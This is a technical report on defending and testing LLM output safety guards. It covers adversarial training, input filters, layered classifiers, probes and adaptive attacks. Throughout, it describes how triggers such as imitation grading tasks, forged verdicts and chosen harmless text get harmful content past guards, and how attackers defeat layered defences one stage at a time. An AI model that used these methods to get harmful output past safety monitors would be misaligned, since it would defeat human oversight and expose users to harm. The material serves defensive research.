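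The bypass rate for hard labels comes from an easier test, which used the same added passages as the training data. Segment-max scored 1.2% to 2.0% on that test, so all three targets were about equally good at stopping the original attack. A developer who measured only the bypass rate would have no reason to avoid the two targets that create a blind spot.

The guards with the blind spot seem to ignore the added passage completely, since they flagged harmless texts about equally often whether the passage was harmful or harmless. After clean-copy training, Shieldstral flagged 0.8% of texts with a harmful passage and 0.7% of those with a harmless one. After training with hard labels, it flagged 8.0% to 8.6% and 7.8% to 8.2%, respectively. An attacker could therefore get past either guard by putting harmful content in the added passage. Segment-max training avoided this, and the resulting guard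 flagged at least 95.5% of harmless texts followed by harmful passages that were new to it.

Hard labels made Shieldstral much better at detecting harm in ordinary texts, with recall of about 84%, but more than doubled its false-positive rate. If 100 of 10,000 responses were harmful, the guard with hard labels would catch about 84 and raise about 1,360 false alarms, while the segment-max guard would catch about 47 and raise about 520. Both guards' thresholds could be changed, but the higher AUROC with hard labels shows that the guards differ in more than their thresholds.

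Part of the gain may not carry over to new data. Training with hard labels cut false alarms on one collection of harmless but alarming prompts from 51.5% to under 1%, but the rate on a similar, much smaller collection rose from 6.7% to between 8.0% and 10.7%. Kanwat drew his pool of texts partly from the first collection, so the guard may have learned to recognise that collection's style.

Hard labels might work well if the developer labelled a text as unsafe whenever any part of it was harmful. The third row of the table of targets would then have a label of 1, which would remove the main cause of the blind spot. Kanwat didn't test this. It would require reliable labels for every segment, whereas segment-max training gets its targets from the guard itself.

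### The cost on other guards

Kanwat also tried segment-max training on two other guards, running each once and using the easier test. On Llama Guard 3 1B, the bypass rate fell from 82.0% to 2.5%. On Qwen3Guard 0.6B, it fell from 9.5% to zero, but this is weak evidence about the method because the test consisted mostly of attacks that Qwen3Guard already resisted.

The side effects were larger than on Shieldstral. The table shows how often each guard flagged a harmless text that contained an imitation task with a harmless passage, where every flag is a false alarm:

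| Guard | Before training | After training | Ordinary harmless texts, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shieldstral 3B | 0.2% | 0.7% | 5.2–5.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 2.4% | 22.5% | 15.0% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 10.5% | 25.9% | 23.3% |

Kanwat doesn't know why the rates rose so much on the other two guards. The attack may have been hiding their usual false alarms. Before training, Llama Guard wrongly flagged 16.9% of ordinary harmless texts but only 2.4% of those with an imitation task, presumably because the task made it pass almost everything. A guard that resists the imitation should make its usual mistakes again. This would account for most of the increase on both guards, but it doesn't explain why Shieldstral's rate stayed well below its normal level.

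The increase in false positives also seems to be limited to texts that closely resemble an attack. Llama Guard's false-positive rate on forms, logs and other structured texts was 23.4% before training and 23.0% afterwards. Most applications rarely handle harmless texts that contain a complete imitation of a grading task. The increase would matter more for an application that discusses content moderation or processes records from other guards.

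### Guards that reason before answering

Some developers train guards to write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. In principle, this could help a guard detect a second task in a text. *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025) describes the usual method, in which a larger model, DeepSeek-R1, writes explanations for labelled examples and a smaller model learns to produce both the explanation and the label. In its experiments, performance improved rapidly between 1,000 and 2,500 training examples and levelled off after about 5,000.

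It is less clear whether the reasoning improves accuracy. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) trained two versions of the same 1-billion-parameter Llama model on 127,465 examples, one to write its reasoning before the label and the other to give only the label. The reasoning version had an F1 score of 81.35 and the label-only version 81.42. A 395-million-parameter encoder, also trained only on labels, scored 82.90 with about a hundredth of the computation of a reasoning guard.

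Na also found signs that the verdict comes before the reasoning. When he had a reasoning guard write several new explanations for the same input, the majority verdict changed in only about 5% of cases. A simple classifier applied to the guard's internal activations was as confident that the content was harmful near the start of the explanation as at the end. If this is typical, a trigger that changes the guard's first impression will probably change the explanation too. However, Na tested robustness to incorrect training labels, not to triggers.

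Reasoning can also make a guard harder to adjust. With the threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate, the encoder flagged 44.8% of harmful texts and the reasoning guard flagged 10.1%. Na attributes the difference to the reasoning guard's scores, which cluster near 0 and 1 and so rank borderline texts poorly. The two guards also differ in architecture, so reasoning may not be the only cause.

Newer guards keep their intermediate reasoning steps as internal vectors instead of writing them out. *RealGuard* (2026) reports an average F1 about 1 to 2 points higher than a guard with written reasoning, while using at least 80 times fewer reasoning tokens. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) found that, in six of nine tests on prompts, a guard of this kind beat the written-reasoning guard used to train it. These results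 suggest that a guard can do without most of the written reasoning.

Reasoning may be more useful when a guard has to apply an unfamiliar policy. On a test of this ability, *Shieldstral* reports an F1 of 94.1 for gpt-oss-safeguard, which writes out its reasoning, and 91.3 for Shieldstral, which doesn't. The paper attributes the difference partly to reasoning and partly to the larger guard's size and more detailed policy prompts.

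Reasoning does not by itself defend a guard against triggers. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-safeguard to reason and to prioritise instructions in the system message, yet imitation tasks fooled it almost as reliably as they fooled Shieldstral. A guard that reasons might still benefit from adversarial training. The clearest test would be to train two copies of a guard on the same attacked texts, one with written reasoning and one without.

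## Which protections can be placed around a guard?

Developers may be unable to retrain a guard because another company runs it or because they have too few attacked examples. They can still control which text reaches the guard, which other checks run beside it, and what users learn from a refusal. These protections don't change the guard's weights, so developers can combine them with training.

### Filters for improbable text

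Automated searches often produce triggers that no person would write. A filter can look for such text by its perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts it:

**perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ )**

Here N is the number of tokens, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave token i based on the tokens before it. Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. Their product is 0.001, and the perplexity is the fourth root of 1,000, or about 5.6. Picking each token at random from 5.6 equally likely options would give the same perplexity. Four tokens of gibberish with a probability of 0.001 each have a perplexity of 1,000, so a threshold of 100 would separate the two texts.

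Averaging perplexity over a long answer can hide a short trigger. If a 400-token answer has a perplexity of 10 and a 10-token trigger has a perplexity of 10,000, the two together have a perplexity of about 12. A filter for outputs therefore has to score short stretches of text, but harmless code, chemical names and rare languages can look improbable too. The filter also needs its own pass through a model, without the prompt. The language model that wrote the answer has already calculated a probability for every token, but those probabilities depend on the prompt, so a trigger that the prompt asked for would have been probable.

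Khachaturov and Mullins (2025), in *Adversarial Suffix Filtering*, note that later attacks got past perplexity filters with simple repetition, which makes text easier to predict. Fluent triggers, such as an imitation task, a forged verdict or a paragraph of harmless prose, don't need repetition because their perplexity is already close to that of the text around them. A threshold low enough to catch them would also flag a lot of ordinary writing.

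Khachaturov and Mullins detect adversarial suffixes with a small trained encoder rather than by measuring perplexity. These suffixes are strings that attackers append to a prompt to make a model comply. The filter splits the prompt into sentence-like segments, and the encoder labels each one as ordinary or suspicious. The filter ignores a suspicious label if the segments on both sides are ordinary, then deletes the remaining suspicious segments or raises a warning. The training examples combined ordinary instructions with suffixes from a collection of 419,429. They report that the filter cut the success rate of leading suffix attacks to below 4%.

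Those suffixes came from three related automated attacks and are often meaningless strings, so the result is weak evidence about fluent triggers. The filter also works on prompts and relies on the suspicious text being at the end, whereas a trigger could be anywhere in a model's answer.

One advantage of deletion for an output guard is that removing a trigger restores the original text. But if a filter deletes a harmful passage by mistake, the guard checks only the harmless text that remains. The application should therefore deliver only the text that the guard checked, or have the guard check the text both before and after deletion.

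Erase-and-check, an earlier method that Khachaturov and Mullins describe, deletes different parts of a text, has a guard check what remains each time, and flags the text if the guard flags any version. If one deletion removes exactly the trigger, the guard sees the original harmful text. If the guard flags that original, erase-and-check is certain to flag the attacked version, whatever words the trigger contains.

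The guarantee covers only triggers up to a chosen length, and the number of checks depends on where the trigger can be. For a 300-token text and a trigger of at most 20 tokens, the method needs 21 checks if the trigger is always at the end and 5,811 if it can be an unbroken block anywhere in the text. If the trigger's tokens can be scattered, there are too many checks to run. Each additional check also adds a chance of a false alarm.

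### Escaping and fencing

A developer can escape the text under review, which means changing special characters so that the text can't contain the labels in the guard's prompt. Programmers often protect databases in the same way, by escaping user input so that it can't be run as commands. Fencing leaves the text unchanged but encloses it between markers, such as a random code that an attacker can't predict.

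Escaping had little effect on target rebinding on Shieldstral, although Kanwat had predicted that it would stop the attack. The bypass rate was 100% in his main run, which had none of these protections. It was 88% when he escaped brackets, 91% when he removed labels, and 93% with a random fence. Adding a warning about injected instructions to the guard's policy made no difference, probably because an imitation task doesn't need to contain instructions.

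Escaping works for databases because they follow fixed rules about which characters form a command, but language models have no such rules. Seven different label styles all bypassed Shieldstral, at rates from 83% to 100%, so the guard seems to respond to the general appearance of a task, which remains when the brackets are changed. The random fence probably failed for the same reason as the untrained boundary tokens.

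The result for removing labels is harder to explain. When Kanwat used the same words without any labels, no requests got through, so his removal step may have left something that still looked like a label. These protections need almost no computation, but a developer shouldn't rely on them for a guard that hasn't learned to use them.

### Matching structure and scoring segments

Kanwat also tested two protections that look for the structure of an attack. The structure detector flags any text that contains an item from a fixed list of control tokens and label-like strings, and sends everything else to the guard. Segment scoring splits the text at the same items, has the guard score each segment and the whole text, and uses the highest score. Segment-max training uses the same calculation to set its targets, but segment scoring repeats it for every text the guard checks.

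Both protections stopped every attack from the families used in training. The table shows how they did on held-out attacks and on two kinds of harmless text:

| Protection | Held-out attacks that got through | Harmless structured texts flagged | Harmless texts with a harmless imitation task flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 5.8% | 0.2% |
| Structure detector and guard | 23.2% | 58.6% | 87.5% |
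| Segment scoring | 23.4% | 9.8% | 13.0% |
| Segment-max training | 0.8–1.6% | 5.0% | 0.7% |

The two protections failed at almost the same rate because they use the same list. Nearly all of the attacks that got through came from two families with labels in languages the list didn't cover, which got past the detector 97.2% and 88.4% of the time. A list that included those languages would have caught both. The 23% figure therefore measures how well the list covered the attacks in this test. An attacker who knew the list could avoid it, and the detector would then have little or no effect.

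These protections have very different drawbacks. On its own, the detector flagged 54.8% of harmless structured texts. If 500 of an application's 10,000 daily responses were texts like these, it would block about 274 of them by mistake. The detector had almost no effect on ordinary prompts, where the false-positive rate stayed at 5.9%. A developer could still use it to decide which texts need a check that takes more computation, since a false alarm would then only add some computation.

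Segment scoring is more selective because a label counts against a text only if the guard also finds harm in one of the segments. The guard has to run once for every segment, and each run can raise a false alarm. If a guard wrongly flagged 5% of harmless segments, independently of each other, it would flag 23% of harmless texts with five segments. In Kanwat's test, the false-alarm rate rose much less, from 5.8% to 9.8%.

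Segment scoring can also miss harm that comes only from combining the parts. The whole-text score should catch this harm, but a trigger lowers that score. Splitting texts at fixed lengths would remove the need for a list, and Kanwat cites guidance from Meta to scan long inputs in segments. He didn't test fixed-length splitting, which could cut a harmful passage into parts that look harmless.

### Adding a second guard

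A developer can also run two guards and block a text if either one flags it. A harmful text then gets through only if both miss it:

**P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses | first misses)**

Suppose each of two guards misses 10% of harmful texts. If their errors are independent, the second guard misses 10% of the texts that the first missed, and the pair misses 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. If they share half their errors, the second guard misses half of the texts that the first missed, and the pair misses 0.1 × 0.5 = 5%. Some overlap is likely, because guards often learn from the same public datasets and some texts are difficult for any guard.

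The second guard also adds false alarms. If each guard flags 5% of harmless texts, the pair flags 9.75% when their errors are independent and 7.5% when half of each guard's false alarms are shared with the other. To keep the original false-positive rate, the developer would have to raise the thresholds, which would give up some of the gain in detection.

The overlap matters even more under attack, because a second guard is most useful when the same trigger doesn't work on both. Suppose a trigger raises the first guard's miss rate to 90% but leaves the second guard's at 10%. No more than 10% of harmful texts can then get through, because each must also get past the second guard. If the trigger raises both miss rates to 90%, at least 80% get through.

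Evidence is mixed on how often a trigger that fools one guard also fools another. The statement that fooled Llama Guard 3 on phishing emails made Prompt Guard 2 stricter. Other triggers have transferred between guards of the same type, so two such guards may fail together. Pairing an LLM-based guard with an embedding-based classifier seems safer because target rebinding can't occur in the classifier, but adding a harmless paragraph might still make both less effective.

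Layers also offer less protection if an attacker can defeat them one at a time. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026) used this approach against a system that checked both prompts and responses. Their attack succeeded on 71% of harmful requests, compared with 0% for an earlier attack. They set the thresholds so that the system refused 15% of harmless queries. They say this rate is impractically high for most applications, so a normal deployment would have less strict checks.

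McKenzie and colleagues' first recommendation is to hide which layer blocked a request by making all refusals look similar. For example, the language model could write the refusal even when a classifier made the decision. Suppose a system has three layers, and an attacker has 100 candidate methods for each, one of which works. An attacker who can tell which layer blocked a request can test the layers separately, which takes at most 300 attempts. Otherwise, the attacker has to test combinations of methods, which takes up to 1 million attempts. At the time of the study, Claude Opus 4's interface disclosed which component had blocked a query, and an attacker could infer this for GPT-5 from indirect signals.

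Response times can reveal the same information, because a request that fails the first check gets a faster reply. The paper therefore recommends running every stage even after one has flagged the request. This means generating some answers that nobody will see. If the system blocks 1% of requests, it generates roughly 1% more answers, but the increase could be much larger during an attack.

Attacks developed on other models are harder to prevent. McKenzie and colleagues advise developers not to release their guards, or closely related models, as open weights or through a public moderation service. They also recommend guards that differ from the models an attacker could practise on, such as guards fine-tuned on private data or built from an unpublished model. But secrecy isn't a complete defence, as the attacks on GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro showed. A company that uses a published guard can't hide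 the original weights, but it can fine-tune its own copy.

Adding more layers does not make up for weak ones. In the same study, a general-purpose Gemma 2 model with a few examples in its prompt did better overall than ShieldGemma, which Google had fine-tuned from the same base model.

### Guards that see more than the response

Anthropic has published two papers on layered guards for its Claude models. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained one classifier for prompts and another for responses. A language model writes the training examples from a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden content, so developers can extend the system to a new type of harm by changing the list and generating new examples. After every token, the response classifier scores how likely the complete response is to be harmful, and the system stops the response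 when the score passes a threshold.

In the paper's example, which used a sample of prompts from people who had tried to break the system, attacks succeeded about 14% of the time with no classifier, 2% with the prompt classifier, and 0.5% when the response classifier was added. The response classifier stopped three quarters of the attacks that had got past the prompt classifier. This early prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, which would have made it unusable in practice. A later version, which covered only chemical weapons, refused an additional 0.38% of traffic and needed 23.7% more computation than the unguarded model.

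*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found that a response can look harmless to a guard that hasn't seen the prompt, for example when the user has asked the model to use code words. The paper replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the response together with the conversation that led to it. This helps mainly against disguised content, and less against triggers, which leave the harmful content readable even without the prompt.

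McKenzie and colleagues instead kept the user's prompt away from the response check, because text that fooled the prompt check might also fool a second check that read the same prompt. Reading the prompt is a real disadvantage for an exchange classifier that faces triggers, since the attacker can put a trigger there directly. With a guard that reads only responses, the attacker has to get the language model to write the trigger. She and colleagues reversed verdicts by adding documents to queries, which suggests that this difference matters in practice. Using both types of guard would provide context while keeping one check out of the attacker's direct reach, but it would cost more to run.

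The exchange classifier needed about 50% more computation than the older pair. Cunningham and colleagues reduced the computation with a cascade, in which a small classifier screens all traffic and passes about 10% of it to a larger one. The small classifier can raise many false alarms because the texts it flags are checked again rather than refused.

They then replaced the small classifier with a linear probe, a weighted sum over the guarded model's internal activations. The score has the same form as an embedding-based classifier's, but the probe calculates it at every token. The model already computes these activations as it generates the response, so the probe adds almost no computation. In the paper's example, a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

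Training the probe is complicated because each label applies to a whole exchange, and a harmful response may begin harmlessly. The researchers average the margin over 16 tokens so that one unusual token can't cause a refusal. In training, they give the most weight to the tokens where the probe is most confident of harm, so it can score a harmless opening as harmless without a large penalty, even if the exchange is labelled harmful.

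In the final system, the probe monitors every exchange and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier. For those exchanges, the system adds 0.55 times the probe's margin to 0.45 times the classifier's. The table compares the four versions:

| System | Computation, relative to the first row | Traffic refused | Serious vulnerabilities found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt classifier and response classifier | 100% | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 queries |
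| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe and classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

The second column compares the guards with one another, not with the model they protect. If the older pair still added about 24% to the model's computation, as in the 2025 paper, the final version would add less than 1%. Most of the fall in refusals that Cunningham and colleagues report, from 0.38% in 2025 to 0.05%, doesn't come from the new design, because their own version of the older design refused only 0.073%.

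The security figures don't establish a ranking either. One vulnerability in 198,000 queries is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.028 per thousand, above the 0.019 observed for the oldest design. Experts outside the paid testing programme also found attacks on the two-stage cascade that worked across a whole set of dangerous questions, although this took considerable effort and automated tools.

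The paper provides rare evidence about whether different guards make the same errors. On about 7,000 stored exchanges from earlier attacks, the scores of the probe and a separate classifier were less closely correlated than those of two separate classifiers. Combining the probe with one classifier also stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers, and used less compute. The weights for combining the scores were chosen on the test data, but equal weights did almost as well. The stored attacks were not designed to beat this combination, so a targeted attack could make the errors overlap more.

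The probe in the study flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did. To use a probe, a developer also needs access to the model's activations, which customers of a closed model don't have. Like an embedding-based classifier, a linear probe shouldn't suffer from target rebinding, but the trigger still changes the activations the probe reads. McKenzie and colleagues cite earlier work in which activation monitors were evaded.

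### Streaming and certified guards

A guard that checks a response as the model writes it can detect harmful content and stop the response before a later trigger appears. McKenzie and colleagues point out that this would rule out triggers placed at the end, though a trigger at the beginning could still work. However, users see everything written before the guard stops the response, and could combine fragments from several attempts. The system also has to act on the verdict immediately. In Anthropic's early tests, an implementation error let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged a response.

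*C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) combines a streaming guard with a statistical guarantee. It divides a response into claims, which are roughly sentences, and the guard checks the text after each one. If the guard flags the text, the language model deletes the latest claim and writes another. If the model keeps getting stuck, the method makes random changes to the model's stored internal state to get more varied attempts.

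The guarantee concerns the average risk of the responses, where the risk of one response is 1 minus the guard's probability for "safe". The developer runs the system on N calibration prompts and measures the average risk R̂. The framework then calculates an upper bound r̂ that the true average will exceed with a probability of at most δ. One version of the bound is the value of r̂ above R̂ that solves

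**R̂ ln(R̂ / r̂) + (1 − R̂) ln((1 − R̂) / (1 − r̂)) = ln(1/δ) / N**

Kang and colleagues use the lower of this bound and a second one based on the binomial distribution. With an average risk of 0.05 and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 0.08 for 500 prompts and about 0.12 for 100. Given a maximum acceptable risk, a related theorem identifies settings that keep the system's risk below it, with a correction for testing many settings.

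The bound depends on two conditions that an attacker can break. The first is that the calibration prompts are representative of the prompts the system will receive. An attacker deliberately chooses unusual prompts, and the paper acknowledges that new attack strategies could undermine the guarantee.

The second is that the guard's score reflects real harm. Suppose 10% of responses are harmful and the guard gives each a risk of 0.9, which adds 0.09 to the average. If a trigger lowers each of those scores to 0.02, they add only 0.002. A successful trigger can therefore make the system look safer even though the responses are just as harmful. The main tests used ShieldGemma 9B as the guard. In the separate study by Eiras and colleagues, it missed half of unaltered harmful responses.

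The tests included attacks, but Kang and colleagues had tuned the added text to make the language model answer, not to get past the guard. The results therefore show that the bound can hold for known types of attack when calibration covers them, but they do not show that it holds when someone attacks the guard itself.

According to another theorem, the method without its random changes produces the same mix of responses as repeatedly writing complete answers and keeping only those the guard clears. The theorem depends on the assumption that once the guard flags the beginning of a response, it will flag every continuation. A trigger after the harmful content breaks this assumption, because the guard would flag the beginning but clear the whole. The method is then stricter than the theorem predicts, since it deletes the harmful claim before the trigger appears. A trigger at the beginning is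 more dangerous because the guard may clear every claim, in which case the assumption holds but the harmful response still gets through.

The claim also seems to be wrong in general. Suppose a model begins half its answers with claim A and half with claim B, and the guard rejects half of the continuations after A and none after B. If the system kept only complete answers that the guard clears, one third of them would begin with A. The claim-by-claim method rewrites only the rejected continuation, so half of its answers still begin with A. This difference affects the mix of responses but not the bound on average risk, which comes from measurements of the system's actual output.

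The method took about 7 seconds per response, or under 5 when the guard reused its earlier calculations, compared with over 40 seconds for writing ten complete answers and choosing the safest. The bound works for any measure of risk between 0 and 1, so a developer could have people label the calibration responses. The bound would then limit the actual rate of harmful responses, but only for prompts like those in the calibration set.

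## How should a defence be tested?

The simplest way to test a defence is to run a list of known attacks against it. This overstates robustness, because a real attacker doesn't have to choose from the list. If a guard blocks 99 of 100 listed attacks, the success rate in the test is 1%, but an attacker who finds the one that works can use it every time. The developer may also have trained the guard on the same attacks, or on similar ones, and the guard may then do much worse on new attacks.

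A stronger test uses an adaptive attack, which the tester designs with knowledge of the defence and adjusts to its responses. This follows the usual practice in computer security of assuming that the attacker knows how the system works. Even an adaptive test can't prove that a defence is robust, but the harder the tester tries and fails to break it, the stronger the evidence that it is.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

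Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the same defences:

| Approach | Defences | Success of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the model's prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Over 95%, over 95%, 98% |
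| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, Meta SecAlign | 100%, 100%, 96% |
| A separate detector | Protect AI, Prompt Guard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Over 90%, over 90%, over 90%, 71% |
| Information hidden from the attacker | MELON, Data Sentinel | 95%, over 80% |

The figure for Data Sentinel is the accuracy with which the model carried out the attacker's task instead of its own.

Some of these results can be compared directly with figures for fixed attacks on the same benchmark. Fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% against Meta SecAlign, a successor to SecAlign. The defences and tasks were the same in both tests, so the difference comes from the attacks.

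Attacks can succeed more often when the attacker knows how a defence works. MELON, for example, relies on a hidden check that the attacker is assumed not to know about. An automated search got past it 76% of the time without being told how it worked, and 95% of the time with full knowledge of the design. A developer who tests a secret defence only against uninformed attackers will therefore overestimate it, although secrecy gave MELON little protection even against those attackers.

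Of the 12 defences, the four detectors are the most similar to output guards, but they detect injected instructions, and at least three of them are small encoders with a classification step. The search also had access to each detector's confidence score. The results are strong evidence that a good score on a fixed list of attacks means little, but weaker evidence about how an LLM-based output guard would perform. Combining several detectors didn't stop the attacks either. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers.

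The percentages can't be used to rank the defences, because the researchers tested each defence on the benchmark from its original paper. They also don't measure how difficult the attacks were, because the researchers deliberately assumed an attacker with a lot of computing power. The automated attacks weren't the strongest available either. In a competition with over 500 participants, people collectively succeeded in every scenario of a selected subset, whereas the automated search succeeded in 69% of them. This doesn't mean that a typical person does better than the search, since hundreds of people will try a wider range of ideas than one program.

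### Common injections and searched additions on Jev

In *FlipJev*, Liu, Wang and Xiao (2026) make a similar comparison for one typed decision model, Jev. They added common prompt injections to emails and asked Jev a question about each email. In 10,240 paired tests, no injection changed a correct answer. If those tests had been a random sample of all possible attacks, the true success rate would almost certainly be below 0.04%.

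They then used the probabilities that Jev returns to search for short additions that would change its answers on many documents. The search covered nine ordinary classification tasks, such as deciding whether a news story is about sport. For each dataset, they found one addition and tested it on documents that the search hadn't used. The additions changed 114 of 264 correct answers, or 43% (95% interval 37% to 49%), while a neutral note changed none. The first test didn't reveal this weakness, despite its 10,240 trials, because they all used the same few kinds of attack.

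The 43% is an average over tasks unrelated to safety, where the rate ranged from 10% to 67%, so it does not measure how often a safety guard is bypassed. Liu and colleagues also tested Jev on two collections of records of AI agents' actions, where it had to judge whether the agent behaved safely. One addition per collection changed 30% of correct "unsafe" verdicts to "safe" in one collection and 3% in the other. Each test used only 30 records, so the 30% has an uncertainty interval from 15% to 49%.

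The additions also worked on tasks they weren't designed for. In the most extreme case, one addition changed 90% to 100% of the answers in five other datasets, each with its own question. The average over all 72 combinations of addition and new dataset was 18%. Even so, an attacker could develop an addition on an application that allows many queries and use it on another that allows very few. A test that limits the attacker to a few queries on the target doesn't cover this possibility.

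Liu and colleagues repeated each apparent success because Jev's probabilities vary slightly between identical requests. In a separate search that targeted one document at a time, they changed 58 of 180 answers, and 50 of those changes recurred in at least six of ten new attempts.

### A trained guard under adaptive attack

The best example for output guards is the version of Shieldstral that Kanwat trained to score a text at least as high as its most harmful part. He tested it with and without boundary tokens, always on texts that it flagged when nobody was attacking:

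| Test | Trained guard | With boundary tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out families, average over attacks | 0.8–1.6% | 0.9% |
| All attack forms in the benchmark, any success counts | 4 of 50 | 4 of 50 |
| Search guided by the guard's scores | 47 of 50 | 34 of 50 |
| Same search, harmless text only | 26 of 50 | Not run |
| Search that uses the guard's weights | 20 of 20 | Not run |
| Any of the attacks, without the harmless-text test | 49 of 50 | At least 34 of 50 |

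The same guard therefore has a bypass rate of about 1%, 8% or 98%, depending on the test. All three figures are correct, and the differences between the tests explain most of the variation.

Leaving whole families of attacks out of training gives a better test than leaving out individual attacks, because the guard can't succeed by recognising a structure it has already seen. But the tester still decides which differences define a family. Kanwat's held-out families used label styles, languages and numbers of imitation tasks that were missing from the training data, but didn't vary the position of the added text.

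The score-guided search could vary the position, and most of its successes used a position that appeared in fewer than 2% of the attacked training examples. In every success, the harmless passage was an ordinary user prompt from a collection that the held-out test hadn't used. Kanwat can't say which change mattered more, because the search made both at once.

Part of the difference between 1% and 8% comes from how the tests count successes. The 1% is an average over attacks, while the 8% is a worst case per item, which counts a text as cleared if any attack clears it. The worst-case figure is appropriate when an attacker can keep trying until something works. If three attacks each clear a different third of the texts, the average success rate is 33%, but the worst case per item is 100%.

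Kanwat made 684 attempts on each of the 50 texts to get the 8%, and every attempt failed on 46 of them. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, at least one would have worked on 99.9% of the texts. The guard's failures against these attacks therefore seem to be concentrated on a few texts. This is much better for the defender than the same average success rate spread over all the texts, but the average alone doesn't show which of the two happened.

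The searches also depend on a query budget, the number of times the attacker may query the guard for each text. Kanwat allowed 300 queries in the search guided by scores. When that search could add only harmless text, its first choice got 6% of the texts past the guard, but the best choice within the budget got 52% past. Jev showed the same pattern. Most of the successes on single documents came after more than 1,000 queries, and the success rate was still rising when the searches stopped at 2,000. A success rate that is still rising when a test ends is a lower bound on what an attacker with a larger budget could achieve.

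The realistic number of queries to allow an attacker in a test depends on the application. A service that suspends an account after 20 blocked requests makes a 300-query search much harder, but suspension doesn't help if the attacker can practise on a published copy of the guard. The attacker in Kanwat's adaptive tests could also see the scores, which most applications don't reveal. The result of 47 out of 50 is therefore relevant to a guard with published weights, but it probably overstates the risk for a private guard that returns only a verdict.

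The boundary tokens made a clear difference only in the search guided by scores, where they reduced the number of cleared texts from 47 to 34. This comparison uses one training run for each version. Kanwat ran the attack that uses the guard's weights only on the version without boundary tokens, where it cleared all 20 texts tried. The worst case for the version with boundary tokens may therefore be well above 34.

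Kanwat added the score-guided search after seeing a first round of test results, and recorded it as a departure from his plan. Without it, the published figures for the version with boundary tokens would have been about 1% and 8%, both within the targets he had set in advance. A less persistent researcher could have stopped there and reported that the guard was robust.

### What the harmless-text control reveals

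A control repeats a test without the ingredient that supposedly makes the attack work. Kanwat's control kept the same search, budget and collection of harmless passages but left out any imitation of the guard's task. It cleared 26 of the 47 texts that the full search had cleared.

Target rebinding isn't necessary for those 26 texts, because an attacker can get them past the guard by choosing the right harmless text to put around the harmful request. Even if further training made the guard completely immune to imitation tasks, a search would still get about half of the 50 texts past it. For another 21 texts, only the search with an imitation task succeeded, so imitation seems to matter for those, at least within this budget.

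In the control, harmless text alone got 35 of the 50 texts past the guard before training and 26 afterwards. Training almost eliminated the familiar imitation attacks but reduced this weakness much less. The success rate of the first harmless passage tried fell from 28% to 6%, so an attacker now needs more attempts, but still a realistic number.

The control suggests that the guard needs training examples that place the harmful part at varied positions within ordinary harmless text, as well as imitation tasks. Without the control, 47 out of 50 would have looked like evidence that the guard still confuses imitation tasks with its own task, and a developer would probably have added more imitation tasks to the training data.

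### What the denominator hides

A bypass rate covers only the texts that the guard flags without an attack. Let m be the miss rate without an attack and b the bypass rate. If the texts that the guard already missed stay cleared, then

**miss rate under attack = m + (1 − m) × b**

If a guard misses 50% of harmful texts and has a bypass rate of 1%, the total share of harmful texts that get past it under attack is 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.01 = 50.5%. The low bypass rate is accurate, but half of the harmful texts get past this guard without any trigger.

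The table applies the formula to the five guards in Kanwat's benchmark. The third column is hypothetical, and shows what each guard would miss if a defence reduced its bypass rate to 1%. The last column uses the strongest attack he found for each guard:

| Guard | Miss rate, no attack | With a bypass rate of 1% | With the strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 10.7% | 11.6% | 94.1% |
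| Llama Guard 3 1B | 37.7% | 38.3% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 43.5% | 44.1% | 100% |
| Shieldstral 3B | 50.0% | 50.5% | 99.6% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 72.0% | 72.3% | 100% |

Even with a bypass rate of 44%, Qwen3Guard would miss no more of these harmful texts than Shieldstral misses with no attack. A developer who compared the two by bypass rate alone could therefore choose the guard that misses more harmful texts.

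The denominator of the bypass rate can also change when a developer modifies a guard. Suppose a guard flags 100 harmful texts, and a trigger gets the 20 flagged with the least confidence past it, for a bypass rate of 20%. If a new version misses those 20 texts even without a trigger, and still flags the other 80 under attack, its bypass rate is zero. But the same 20 texts get through, and the attacker no longer needs a trigger. A tester can avoid this problem by comparing the two versions on texts that both flag, as Kanwat did for some of his comparisons, and by also reporting the total miss rate.

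### Comparing guards at matched thresholds

On the untrained Shieldstral, lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.1 reduced the success rate of Kanwat's main imitation attack from 100% to 84%. A lower threshold can therefore look like improved robustness, even though the guard itself is the same and raises more false alarms.

A fair comparison of two guards sets their thresholds so that both have the same false-positive rate on the same harmless texts, and then measures their miss rates with and without an attack. Suppose a new guard misses 20% of harmful texts under attack and the old one misses 40%, but the new guard flags 15% of harmless texts and the old one flags 5%. Lowering the old guard's threshold until it also flags 15% might remove the whole difference in miss rates.

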